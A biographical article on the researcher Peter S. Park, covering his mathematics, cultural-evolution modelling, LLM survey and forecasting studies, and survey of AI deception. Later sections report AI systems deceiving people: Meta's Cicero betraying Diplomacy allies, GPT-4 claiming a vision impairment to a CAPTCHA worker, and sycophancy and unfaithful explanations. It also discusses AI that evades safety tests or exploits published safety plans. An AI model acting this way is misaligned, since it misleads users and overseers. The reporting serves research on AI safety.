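# Peter S. Park: from mathematics to research on AI deception at MIT

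## Mathematics and the study of human learning, 2015 to 2023

Peter S. Park is a mathematician and cognitive scientist who works on AI existential safety, which aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. He is the first author of a widely cited survey of AI systems that deceive people, and in 2023 he joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a postdoctoral fellow. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Dr. Peter S. Park* frames his research around OpenAI's goal of building "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is how OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). Park asks whether people who hand their decisions over to such systems would regret it, since they might not be able to take those decisions back.

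Park earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Princeton in 2017 and a doctorate in mathematics from Harvard in 2023, according to his author page at The Conversation. As an undergraduate he also did summer research at Emory University under the number theorist Ken Ono, and at Harvard he held a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation. The Harvard mathematics department's *Newsletter* for 2022–2023 lists his dissertation as "The evolution of human cognition" and his adviser as Joseph Henrich, of Human Evolutionary Biology. Most of the eleven students who received doctorates that year wrote on subjects like mirror symmetry and hyperbolic surfaces, and Henrich is the only adviser listed from another department.

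### Number theory

In early work with Evan Chen and Ashvin Swaminathan, Park studied elliptic curves, which are defined by equations such as y² = x³ − x. Number theorists count the solutions of such an equation when only remainders after division by a prime p are kept. The count, including one extra point added by convention, is near p + 1, and for all but a few primes, a theorem of Hasse limits the difference to at most 2√p. For p = 5, the curve above has seven solutions, or eight with the extra point. This is two more than p + 1, within the theorem's limit of a little over four. The difference can be expressed as an angle between 0 and 180 degrees (here about 117), and one can then study how the angles are distributed as p varies over the primes.

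This curve has complex multiplication, meaning that it has extra symmetries. For such curves, Hecke settled the long-run pattern: half of the primes give exactly 90 degrees, and the angles of the rest are spread evenly. In *Linnik's Theorem for Sato-Tate Laws on Elliptic Curves with Complex Multiplication*, Chen, Park and Swaminathan (2015) proved an upper bound on the first prime whose angle falls in a chosen range. The bound is a constant times (N/w)^A, where w is the width of the range, N is a whole number that measures the arithmetic complexity of the curve, and A is a fixed exponent. Halving the width therefore raises the bound by a fixed factor. Linnik had proved a bound of the same kind for the first prime in an arithmetic progression, such as 4, 11, 18, 25. The proof uses a weighted sum over primes that gives zero weight to any prime whose angle is outside the range. It shows that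 this sum is positive, so at least one prime must have an angle inside the range. The theorem establishes that A exceeds 2 and can be computed, but does not give its value.

A later paper, with Yang Liu and Zhuo Qun Song, has "Riemann Hypothesis" in quotation marks in its title because it concerns an analogue of the hypothesis for period polynomials. These are ordinary polynomials whose coefficients encode certain special values attached to a modular form, a highly symmetric function widely used in number theory. The original hypothesis is that the interesting zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a particular line. The analogue holds for a period polynomial when all its roots lie on a particular circle. Park and his co-authors showed that it holds in all but finitely many cases. Their result has no bearing on the zeta function itself. The three also worked on gaps between numbers that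 are products of distinct primes.

The senior thesis is about words made from two letters, a and b, and their inverses, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹. The only rule is that a letter and its inverse cancel when they are next to each other. This system is called the free group on two generators. A commutator is any word of the form XYX⁻¹Y⁻¹, which means doing X, then Y, then undoing X, then undoing Y. If the order of X and Y made no difference, everything would cancel, so whatever remains measures how far X and Y are from commuting. The shortest nontrivial example is aba⁻¹b⁻¹. Moving its first letter to the end gives ba⁻¹b⁻¹a, and for counting purposes such rotations are one object, called a conjugacy class.

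*Conjugacy Growth of Commutators* (Park, 2019) grew out of the thesis, which Peter Sarnak advised at Princeton. In the paper, Park asks how many classes of commutators there are with exactly k letters. Earlier mathematicians had counted a larger set, the products of any number of commutators. Their method does not carry over, because a product of two commutators need not be a commutator. Park relied on a 1962 theorem by M. J. Wicks that every commutator belongs to the same class as some word of the form ABCA⁻¹B⁻¹C⁻¹ in which nothing cancels.

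In a word like that the first half, ABC, fixes the second half completely. So Park counts the possible first halves, of which there are 4 × 3^(k/2 − 1), and multiplies by the roughly k²/8 ways of cutting one into three pieces. About three quarters of these fail because letters cancel where the pieces meet. He then divides by six, since each class contains six such words on average. For two letters the result, for even k, is

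3^(k/2 − 1) × k²/48,

plus an error that becomes negligible by comparison as k grows. At k = 20 this leading term comes to about 164,000 classes of commutators, among some 174 million classes of words of that length. Commutators are rare for the reason just given: half of the word leaves no freedom in the other half.

Geometrically, if the letters record how a loop winds through a space, commutators correspond to the loops that can form the rim of a doughnut-shaped surface with a single disc cut out. Sarnak was interested in whole-number solutions of the equation x² + y² + z² − xyz − 2 = T. Some of these arise from commutators of two-by-two integer matrices, and he wanted to know how many. A version of Park's count covers the relevant group, but it sorts commutators by word length, while Sarnak's question requires sorting them by T. The count would help answer the question only if word length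 and T increase together. Park hopes for this in the paper but does not prove it.

### Why people misjudge their own skill

Cultural evolution is the theory that learning from other people over generations largely shaped human minds and behaviour. Henrich is one of its leading advocates, and his *Culture, Cognition and Coevolution Lab* at Harvard University develops it using psychology, economics, biology and anthropology. The acknowledgements of Park (2022), *The Evolution of Cognitive Biases in Human Learning*, show how Park came to this field. The economist Eric Maskin suggested the problem, and Will MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, introduced him to Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Henrich advised on the manuscript, and members of his lab held a feedback session on it. A fellowship at the Centre for Effective Altruism paid for part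 of the work.

The paper starts from experiments that the psychologists Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning published in 2018 and 2020. Their subjects had to learn a sorting task, such as matching patients to made-up diseases based on lists of symptoms. Each subject did this 60 times, each time estimating the probability of being right and then immediately learning the correct answer. Three patterns appeared in all six variants, including one that paid people for accuracy. Confidence rose, dipped, and then rose again. At some point it exceeded performance, and the gap kept widening from there. Finally, the confidence curves were almost the same across variants even though subjects performed differently and so received different feedback, so confidence seemed to depend on the number of attempts rather than on performance.

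Someone who revised beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating on evidence, should not behave like this. If such a learner has not ruled out the truth at the start, their estimate will almost certainly converge on it as observations accumulate. Park turns this theorem into a practical test by checking whether what people expect to earn converges with the average of what they have earned so far. A gambler who goes on expecting to profit from a losing lottery fails the test. The theorem concerns an infinite run of observations, so a gap that closed slowly over only 60 trials would prove little, but a growing gap is harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating. Animals apparently do better. Park cites a 2006 review of 13 species, mostly birds, in which all but one foraged or reproduced in ways consistent with Bayesian updating.

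Park gives two reasons why evolution would leave people worse than a bird at learning from noisy feedback. Our ancestors learned most of what they needed from each other, so their own results mattered less as a source of information. Keeping track of noisy results was also risky, since a forager absorbed in remembering which hunts succeeded is more likely to miss an ambush or have an accident. The argument is limited to noisy feedback, because people learn quickly from clear signals, such as a late fee on a credit card.

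In the model, a student tries to learn a task by copying a role model, but cannot tell whether the role model is actually proficient. If the role model is proficient, copying works, and Park calls this imitation. If the role model only looks proficient, the student is in effect working the task out from scratch, which Park calls "de facto innovation". He compares imitation to an exam question, which the teacher has already solved, and de facto innovation to a research problem, which may have no solution. In the model, a fixed share of innovation tasks are impossible.

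The student knows how much has been learned so far and whether there is more to learn, but not how much more. The payoff from each attempt grows with the fraction of the necessary knowledge the student has, and on an impossible task it stays at the minimum. Confidence is the payoff the student should expect from the next attempt. Confidence matters because other foraging opportunities occasionally arise, and the student has to decide whether to break off for them. The student can also abandon the task and role model for a new pair.

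Experience can lower confidence as well as raise it, because as students master the learnable tasks, any task still unfinished becomes more likely to be unlearnable. To illustrate with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks are unlearnable, and that at each step students master half of the remaining learnable tasks. After three steps, about 112 learnable tasks and all 100 unlearnable ones remain, so the chance that an unfinished task is unlearnable has risen from 10% to about 47%. After six steps, only about 14 learnable tasks remain and the chance is 88%. The repeated halving is consistent with the model, which assumes a distribution of difficulty under which each equal gain in knowledge lets students finish the same fraction of the remaining learnable tasks.

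Meanwhile, the student keeps getting better at anything learnable. Suppose the success rate on a learnable but unfinished task is 30% after one step, 60% after three and 80% after six. Multiplying these rates by the chance that the task is learnable gives an overall confidence of 25%, then 32%, then 10%. Confidence rises while the gain in skill outweighs the growing suspicion that the task is impossible, and falls once the suspicion outweighs the gain.

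The model explains the final rise in confidence by letting students time their own progress. Imitation eventually becomes faster than innovation, so with a little effort students can tell which one they have been doing, and at some point this becomes worthwhile. Students who find they have been innovating should quit, while those who find they have been imitating should stay, because they now know the task has an end. In the invented example, the imitators' confidence jumps from 10% to 80%. Park also works through a case by computer in which the two ways of learning are equally fast until knowledge reaches 2 units, after which imitation is twice as fast. The best point to give up on innovation is then about 5.32 units, and the resulting curve has the shape that Sanchez and Dunning found.

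The paper also shows that if copying always worked, confidence would only go up. This result assumes that missing a given amount of knowledge lowers the payoff more on an easy task than on a hard one. Park thinks this assumption is plausible and says someone should check it.

The model probably explains less about the neglect of feedback than it first seems to. Park obtains that result by setting the cost of remembering a payoff so high, for example above everything the student could earn in the remaining time, that the conclusion follows immediately. The paper does not work out how small the cost could be before students began to remember, or offer evidence that the real cost was ever large. The dip in confidence is more interesting because it results from several assumptions combined, none of which includes it. Even so, Park chose a family of parameter values to produce the dip, and he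 presents the result as a demonstration that such a pattern could have evolved. He does not fit the curve to the experimental data. The model also differs from the laboratory experiments, in which subjects had no role model, no impossible tasks and nothing to fear from paying attention. For the theory to apply, habits that evolved in the environment it describes have to persist in the laboratory. Park suspects that they persist at least partly because of genes, but leaves the mechanism open.

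Park acknowledges the model's simplifications. Real people remember some of their results, if only the best, the worst and the most recent. Knowledge is not a single quantity, and most learning falls between pure copying and pure invention. The model also assigns new tasks at random, whereas people choose their teachers partly by watching whom everyone else follows. This last omission matters because Park also wants the theory to help explain bad role models. He points to evidence that students are poor judges of how much their teachers help them, and that people keep following cult leaders and medical charlatans. If the results of following someone are noisy and remembering them takes effort, learners may do reasonably well on average by relying on other cues, such as how fast they are progressing, and still be wrong about a particular teacher for a long time.

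Park proposes testing the theory by adapting the Sanchez–Dunning experiment to include role models, some of whom would give real help while others would only ask open-ended questions. Some tasks would have random answers, making them impossible to learn, and subjects could switch tasks or role models at any time. The theory predicts a visible break in a subject's confidence when they work out which kind of learning is under way, with decisions to quit clustering around the same moment. Park also suggests fieldwork with foraging peoples such as the Hadza of Tanzania, whose way of learning may be closer to the one the model describes. The paper reports no new experimental or field data.

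## First writing and experiments on AI, 2022 to 2024

In the autumn of 2022, while still a doctoral student at Harvard, Park published several posts about AI safety on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, websites where researchers in the field share and criticise ideas. Over the next two years he also ran experiments on language models with Philipp Schoenegger, a researcher in the management department of the London School of Economics.

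### Keeping safety plans secret

In the first post, from early November, Park questioned the field's habit of publishing its research online. Large language models learn to predict and produce language from as much text as AI companies can collect, including the plans of safety researchers. One such plan might be to watch an AI system for a sign of harmful aims and shut it down if the sign appears. A system that has such aims and knows the plan has a reason to hide the sign, so publishing the plan makes it less useful.

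Drawing on game theory, Park thought that overseeing a hostile AI would often resemble rock-paper-scissors rather than chess. A chess player with a perfect strategy could announce it and lose nothing. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it, so the best a player can do is choose at random and keep the choice hidden. The analogy supports less secrecy than Park wanted, though, because a player can safely announce the policy of choosing at random and hide only the particular choice. A tax office can likewise publish its rules for random audits as long as nobody knows whom it will audit next.

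Park proposed that researchers use the Internet mainly for recruitment and advocacy and keep sensitive work off it, as the Manhattan Project had kept its work secret. He was at least 80% confident that publishing a plan reduces its value, but highly uncertain by how much. He acknowledged a drawback, since he had become interested in AI safety by reading the same forums. Commenters thought this drawback too great, because open discussion is how researchers coordinate and how newcomers find the field. One suggested keeping only the details of auditing methods out of the training data. Park replied that the best strategy by far was not to build AGI at all, a view he later campaigned for.

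OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 4 December, Park (2022) reported in *AI can exploit safety plans posted on the Internet* that ChatGPT could list published safety plans, suggest how an AI might get around them, and tailor its suggestions to individual researchers. He presented this as confirmation of a prediction in his first post, which readers had received coolly. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the first post had a net score of 13 from 23 voters, while the top comment, which disagreed with it, had a score of 25 from 17 voters. On LessWrong, the post scored 3 from 13 votes, and the top comment, also critical, scored 9 from 3 votes. The follow-up did worse, with a LessWrong score of −15.

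Readers replied that nobody had disputed the prediction. They already expected future systems to know about published plans, but doubted that it would matter much. One reader said the danger requires a misaligned AI (one with aims its developers did not intend) that can do serious damage with the plans but could not do similar damage without them, and thought few systems would ever fit that description. Park answered that if AI capabilities grow slowly, systems might stay in that range for longer than people expect. ChatGPT's answers do little to settle this, because they show that a model could describe weaknesses in a plan when a user asked, not that a model would become dangerous only because it had read the plan. Another commenter observed that most safety plans aim to stop an AI from acquiring harmful goals, and that an AI that wanted to be safe might benefit from reading them.

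### The limits of interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. Many safety researchers hope it will let them detect dangerous aims before a model acts on them. Park (2022) argued in *The limited upside of interpretability* that it probably will not do so in time. He based the argument on computational irreducibility, an idea he took from ecology.

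The only way to find out what a computationally irreducible system will do is to let it run. The Earth's orbit is different, because an astronomer can calculate the Earth's position far into the future without working through every day in between. A system can be irreducible even if nothing in it is random. In a cellular automaton, for example, a row of cells changes step by step according to a fixed rule, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. Yet changing one cell at the start can drastically change what follows, and for some rules nobody knows a faster way to find the thousandth row than to compute the 999 before it.

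Park expected companies to build AGI by scaling up neural networks, whose internal workings emerge in training with little human design. He thought such systems would resemble organisms, whose behaviour depends on countless interactions among their parts and with their surroundings. Park argued that detailed knowledge of an AI's internals would not tell researchers how it will behave in untested situations, just as ecologists struggle to predict what an invasive species will do in a new habitat.

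Park accepted that simplified models can sometimes predict complex systems. The gas laws relate pressure to temperature without tracking individual molecules, and the biologist Ronald Fisher explained why most sexually reproducing species have about as many sons as daughters. But such models predict only a few things, and rarely with Fisher's precision. Park therefore preferred simple precautions, such as limiting the actions open to an AI and testing it in isolation, as virologists do with dangerous viruses. He cited as a warning the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to build a working model of the brain, which in his view failed because the brain is irreducible. He warned that the AI company Anthropic, which planned to interpret large models circuit by circuit, risked wasting its $580 million in funding the same way.

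The best reply to *The limited upside of interpretability* came from a commenter who agreed that nobody could predict an AGI's actions in detail without running it, but denied that safety requires this. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero either, but anyone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. A rough understanding of an AI's internals might similarly reveal that it is checking whether it is still in a test environment. Another reader said that the same argument would make people unpredictable, since they are complex too, yet we predict them fairly well once we know their goals. A third objected that irreducibility treats predictability as a yes-or-no question when it is a matter of degree. This reader said that chemists predict new cases well and ecologists badly, and that it was too early to know which group interpretability researchers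 would resemble.

The comparison with neuroscience also drew an objection from a commenter who had worked in that field. The commenter said neural networks are easier to study than brains because researchers can read every connection exactly, make identical copies, alter any part and see the result at once. A neuroscientist, by contrast, may train mice for months to get noisy readings from a tiny fraction of their neurons. The commenter added that the Human Brain Project might simply have suffered from bad management and inflated goals.

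In his replies Park retreated from the strongest version of his claim, saying he had meant that useful findings would come slowly, not that there would be none. He doubted that they would come fast enough, and he still thought that deception would be especially hard to find from the inside. Evolution favours animals that leave many descendants, but it gave them a drive for sex, and contraception now lets people have sex without having children. Biologists learned this by watching behaviour, and they still know little about which genes produce the drive. Park expected an AI's deceptive intentions to be at least as hard to read from its internals. But a deceptive AI would behave well while it was being observed, as the reader with the AlphaZero example had pointed out, so the tests that Park preferred also have a serious weakness. He also wrote that he would be much more optimistic about interpretability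 if the AI did not know the researchers' methods, which repeats his argument for secrecy.

The disagreement continued in 2025 among people with far more experience of the research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027. Neel Nanda, who led a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability would not become reliable enough to rule out deception, but was worth having as one safeguard among several. Nanda shared Park's doubts about reliability, but based them on the practical shortcomings of existing methods rather than a general principle like irreducibility. He did not expect tests of behaviour to be reliable either.

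### GPT-3.5 as a survey subject

Some social scientists had proposed using language models in place of human subjects, which would make surveys fast and cheap. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, tested the idea on a version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released in 2022. They took their surveys from Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated 28 psychology studies to check their findings. Half of the 28 would not work with a text-only model, for example because they used pictures. The team ran each of the other 14 on GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times.

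Repeating a multiple-choice question 1,000 times measures how likely one model is to give each answer, which is different from asking 1,000 people. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score, z, and picks one with a probability proportional to e^(z/T). The "temperature" T controls how random the choice is, and the team left it at the default value of 1. At that setting, if one of two answers scores 5 points higher than the other, the model picks it about 148 times as often.

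In six of the 14 studies, GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer every time to a question that the analysis needed, so the team could not run the planned comparison. They called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered matters of opinion as if they had a right answer, and they set the threshold at 99% agreement. In the other eight studies, GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the original findings, or 37.5%. It also matched the Many Labs 2 results in three of the eight, though not the same three. Many Labs 2, which used human subjects, had reproduced four of these eight original findings, only one more than GPT-3.5. The sizes of the model's effects often differed greatly from those in people. For example, people tend to see an expensive scarf as a more generous gift than a cheap coat. In GPT-3.5 this effect was more than ten times as large as in either human sample, by a standard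 measure that compares the difference between groups with the variation within them.

The team then reversed the order of the answer choices, and six of the nine "correct answers" persisted. The table lists five of the nine.

| Question | Answers in original order | Answers in reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Own political orientation | 99.6% strongly conservative | 99.3% strongly liberal |
| Is it permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people? | 100% no | over 99% no |
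| A film star's kiss or $50, both certain | 100% kiss | 100% kiss |
| A 1% chance of the kiss or a 1% chance of $50 | 100% kiss | 54% kiss |
| How much praise for a helpful side effect? | 99.2% "a lot" | 96.3% none |

GPT-3.5 was choosing the last option on the list when asked about its political orientation. Its answer about the trolley was much more stable, staying the same in all 982 runs in which the team told it to respond as a person with a random mix of characteristics, such as a Black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to simulate a varied population by describing its members to a model.

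In the same paper, GPT-3.5 also rated how much five concerns matter to moral judgement: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. Even the runs that had chosen "strongly liberal" gave ratings closer to those of human conservatives than to those of human liberals. But those runs rated fairness higher than human liberals did, authority higher than human conservatives did, and group loyalty about as low as liberals did, which is not a recognisable conservative outlook. Park and colleagues also doubted that the finding would carry over to other kinds of prompt.

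They worried more that widely used AI systems might reduce the diversity of people's thinking, particularly if different models learned the same biases from overlapping training data. The experiment could not test this because it used only one model, which is now several generations old. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that different language models often gave very similar answers to open-ended questions.

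### Forecasting tournaments

A language model may do well in an exam because the questions and answers were in its training data. Forecasting rules this out because nobody knows the answers yet. For *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in a public tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. The tournament ran from July to October 2023 and attracted 843 people. Schoenegger and Park analysed the 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India would land a rover on the Moon and whether American car workers would go on strike. They gave GPT-4 the website's background information and told it to act as an expert forecaster. It forecast each question once, and they compared its answer with the median human forecast at the end of the same day.

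They used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The human crowd averaged 0.07 and GPT-4 averaged 0.20. The crowd was on the right side of 50% for 22 of the 23 questions and GPT-4 for 16. GPT-4's lead over constant guessing was not statistically significant, but with so few questions the study could easily have missed a modest amount of skill.

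In *Who is the better forecaster, humans or generative AI?*, an article for a general audience, Schoenegger and Park (2023) argued that an AI pursuing its own goals against human interests would need long-term plans, which depend on good forecasts. GPT-4's poor forecasting results therefore suggested to them that the danger was still low, but they warned readers not to become complacent, because the models were improving quickly.

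Comparing a single model with a crowd had given the humans an advantage, because individual errors partly cancel out when many people's forecasts are combined. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) gave the models the same advantage. Park and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for studying unusually accurate forecasters, were co-authors. The researchers asked twelve models 31 questions from the next Metaculus tournament, three times each, and took the median forecast for every question. The models' median forecasts scored 0.20 on average, compared with 0.19 for the median forecasts of the 925 human participants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This time the models did better than constant guessing by a statistically significant margin.

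The result is weaker than the title suggests. GPT-4 alone had also scored 0.20 in the earlier tournament, but the human score went from 0.07 then to 0.19 on a different and perhaps harder set of questions. GPT-4 alone now scored 0.15, nominally better than either crowd, so pooling did not improve on the best model. The researchers also tested whether the two crowds were equally accurate, but allowed a margin of 0.081, wider than the 0.06 between the human crowd and constant guessing. The summary of the journal version, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), describes the crowds as "statistically indistinguishable", which is fair for 31 questions.

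Pooling also cannot remove an error that most of the models share. Their forecasts averaged 57%, although only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. This resembles some people's tendency to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2, an Anthropic model, the human median and let them revise their forecasts. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median worked better, giving 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

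These models are long out of date. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably caught up with elite human forecasters. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores dated from 2024. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters in a live contest and found no significant difference. A team of all 274 AI entrants did far worse than the top ten, so the choice of models to pool matters greatly. Poor forecasting is therefore no longer a reason to think that AI systems would be bad at long-term planning.

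## The move to MIT and the survey of AI deception

At MIT, Park joined the physicist Max Tegmark's research group and became a Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellow in AI Existential Safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, runs the fellowship, which is named after a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Tegmark co-founded the institute.

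Tegmark writes in his Future of Life Institute profile that he would trust a superintelligent AI only if he could prove it beneficial. His group therefore uses physics and information theory to turn opaque neural networks into systems people can understand, for example by automatically extracting formulas and hidden symmetries. Park had doubted in 2022 that such work would succeed in time, and he instead pursued his question of whether people would regret handing their decisions to AI. According to the Institute, he studies this with experiments on current systems, evidence from history and evolution, and mathematical models of a future led by AI.

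His best-known work is about current AI systems. In August 2023, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) argued in *AI Deception* that a range of these systems had already learned to deceive people. The journal *Patterns* published the final version, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), *AI deception*, on 10 May 2024. The project began as a check on a single claim by Meta, the company that owns Facebook.

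### Meta's Cicero

The claim was about Cicero, an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each run a European power in 1901 and try to capture most of the map. Every turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then carry out their orders simultaneously. One player's army can support another's attack, so alliances are essential. But according to Meta AI's guide to the game, no agreement is binding and players can misrepresent their plans.

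*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who were not told which games included an AI. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. The Meta team wrote in *Science* that they had achieved this while keeping Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". One of them, Mike Lewis, added on Twitter that it was designed to "never intentionally backstab". Park told Courthouse News that the sentence in *Science* struck him as "suspiciously rosy and overconfident", because betraying an ally at the right moment is such an important part of the game.

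Cicero has two main parts. A planning program predicts what the other players will do and chooses Cicero's orders. A language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, writes messages to fit the plan. Meta's team tried to make Cicero honest mainly by giving the language model the orders Cicero intended to play that turn. To teach it to match messages to plans, they labelled its training messages using another model, trained only on exchanges in which nobody appeared to be lying. They also added a filter to discard messages that did not fit the plan.

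This design left a lot of room for dishonesty. In a test, the filter caught only about 65% of the ill-fitting messages. The program recalculated its plan whenever Cicero sent or received a message, so an honest promise could be outdated minutes later. For future turns, the language model received orders from a program that imitated human players, who often lie in Diplomacy. Another filter removed messages that would hurt Cicero's chances, such as a truthful warning to a neighbour it was about to attack.

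When it came to choosing orders, what Cicero had said earlier counted for little. Cicero played the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ log τ(a),

where u(a) is the expected payoff, τ(a) is the estimated probability that a human would choose a after the same conversation, and λ is 0.003. Suppose Cicero has promised peace, and a human in its position would be 100 times as likely to hold back as to attack. Attacking then costs Cicero only 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014. If payoffs are on the same scale as the league scores, where Cicero averaged 0.258, a fairly small gain is enough to make the attack worthwhile.

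Park and colleagues searched the game transcripts that Meta had released. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Because Cicero made the agreement with Germany before the promise to England, Park and colleagues concluded that it had not merely changed its mind, and they called this premeditated deception. Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. After a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, Cicero explained its absence by telling another player that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

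These cases are hard to reconcile with Lewis's tweet, but they do not show whether Cicero was "largely" honest. That depends on how often it misled people, and Park and colleagues do not report what share of its 5,277 messages were misleading or compare it with human players. The Meta team had already acknowledged that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans. In an evaluation of 126 game situations, experts judged about 7% of the language model's unfiltered messages inconsistent with the plan.

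It is also doubtful that Cicero premeditated anything. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, it reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not consider how a message might affect a relationship later. The promise to England may have been the language model's imitation of what people say in that position, though the effect on England would have been the same. The excuse about a girlfriend was probably imitation too, since the planning program had no way of representing an excuse.

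Later tests suggest that Cicero was not especially good at deception. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen games between Cicero and human players. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans through strategy, but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". These findings do not contradict the transcripts, because Cicero could lie without being convincing, but they do count against Park's description of it as "a master of deception".

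NDTV reported that Meta did not contest the findings when the news agency AFP asked about them in 2024. The company said that Cicero was "purely a research project", trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the research in its products. Park and colleagues had anticipated this defence in the preprint. They argued that techniques developed for games can spread to other products, and that Meta could have studied cooperation with a game that rewards it. They also accused Meta of persuading *Science* to publish a falsehood, but a few selected transcripts are not enough to support that charge.

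### From one game to a survey

Park had the idea for the critique and at first pursued it with Michael Chen and Dan Hendrycks, according to the preprint's contribution statement. Chen, then at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran the fact-finding experiments on Cicero. Hendrycks, a computer scientist who directs the center, provided resources and was largely responsible for suggesting that they widen the project into a survey.

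Simon Goldstein and Aidan O'Gara joined after the project expanded. Goldstein, a philosopher, was then at the Australian Catholic University and the Center for AI Safety, and later moved to the University of Hong Kong. He and Park did most of the planning and writing and are credited as equal contributors. O'Gara, also at the center, contributed substantially to both. He had run experiments in which language models played *Hoodwinked*, a game in which a secret killer must talk their way out of being banished by the other players.

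Under the survey's definition, an AI system deceives when it systematically causes false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This excludes a chatbot that makes up a fact by accident and a deepfake video, since the deceiver there is the person who made the video. The system does not have to believe anything or intend to mislead anyone. Some orchids deceive in much the same sense, as their flowers resemble female insects and males that try to mate with them carry off the pollen.

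The table applies the definition to several of the survey's examples.

| System | False belief | Outcome it served |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II* | An attack is coming where none is planned | Winning the game |
| Pluribus, which plays poker | The program has strong cards | Winning the hand |
| A negotiating program built by Meta | It wants items that it is ready to give up | A better deal |
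| A simulated robot hand | The hand has grasped a ball | Approval from human reviewers |
| GPT-4 | It is a person with poor eyesight | Getting help with an online test |
| Language models answering questions | Common misconceptions are true | Predicting what people write |

The definition covers the robot hand because it does not require a system to know that it is misleading anyone. Researchers at OpenAI trained the hand by having people watch pairs of attempts and choose the better one. The reviewers saw the scene from a single camera angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be holding the ball. The program had no knowledge of the reviewers, but their approval reinforced whatever looked right to them.

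GPT-4's behavior comes closer to what people ordinarily mean by deception. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit testing the model for OpenAI, gave it the task of hiring someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. A human evaluator had given it hints several times when it got stuck, but had not suggested lying.

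Thilo Hagendorff tested language models on a story about a burglar who asks which room contains an expensive item. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room 98.33% of the time. Because the prompt stated that the player wanted to prevent the theft, the test measured whether the model could recognise that a lie would help, not whether it tends to lie on its own initiative.

The survey also counts sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as a form of deception. Ethan Perez and colleagues gave language models a short biography of a user and then asked a political question. The models, especially larger ones, tended to give the opinion expected of someone with that background, such as support for gun control when the user was a Democrat.

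Models can also give false accounts of their own reasoning. Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a story in which a Black man and a White woman approach the narrator. One asks about prices, the other fidgets with their pockets, and the model has to say which was trying to buy drugs. It picked the man, and picked him again when the researchers swapped the two behaviours. Each time it cited his behaviour as evidence and did not mention race. Park and colleagues compare this to self-deception, but acknowledge that self-deception is hard to distinguish from ordinary error.

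### Risks and proposals

Park and colleagues expect people to use deceptive AI for fraud, election interference and terrorist recruitment. They also expect unintended harm. Sycophantic chatbots could entrench users' mistakes and push them further apart politically, and people could gradually leave more decisions to systems that never contradict them.

They warn that, in the long term, humans could lose control of AI. A system with harmful goals might behave well during safety tests and change its behaviour after release, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cut emissions only during official tests. The survey's main evidence is an experiment with simulated organisms. The experimenter measured each organism's replication rate in a separate test to try to remove the fast replicators, but the population evolved to replicate slowly in the test and quickly everywhere else. Organisms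 that happened to slow down in the test survived, without needing to recognise that they were being tested.

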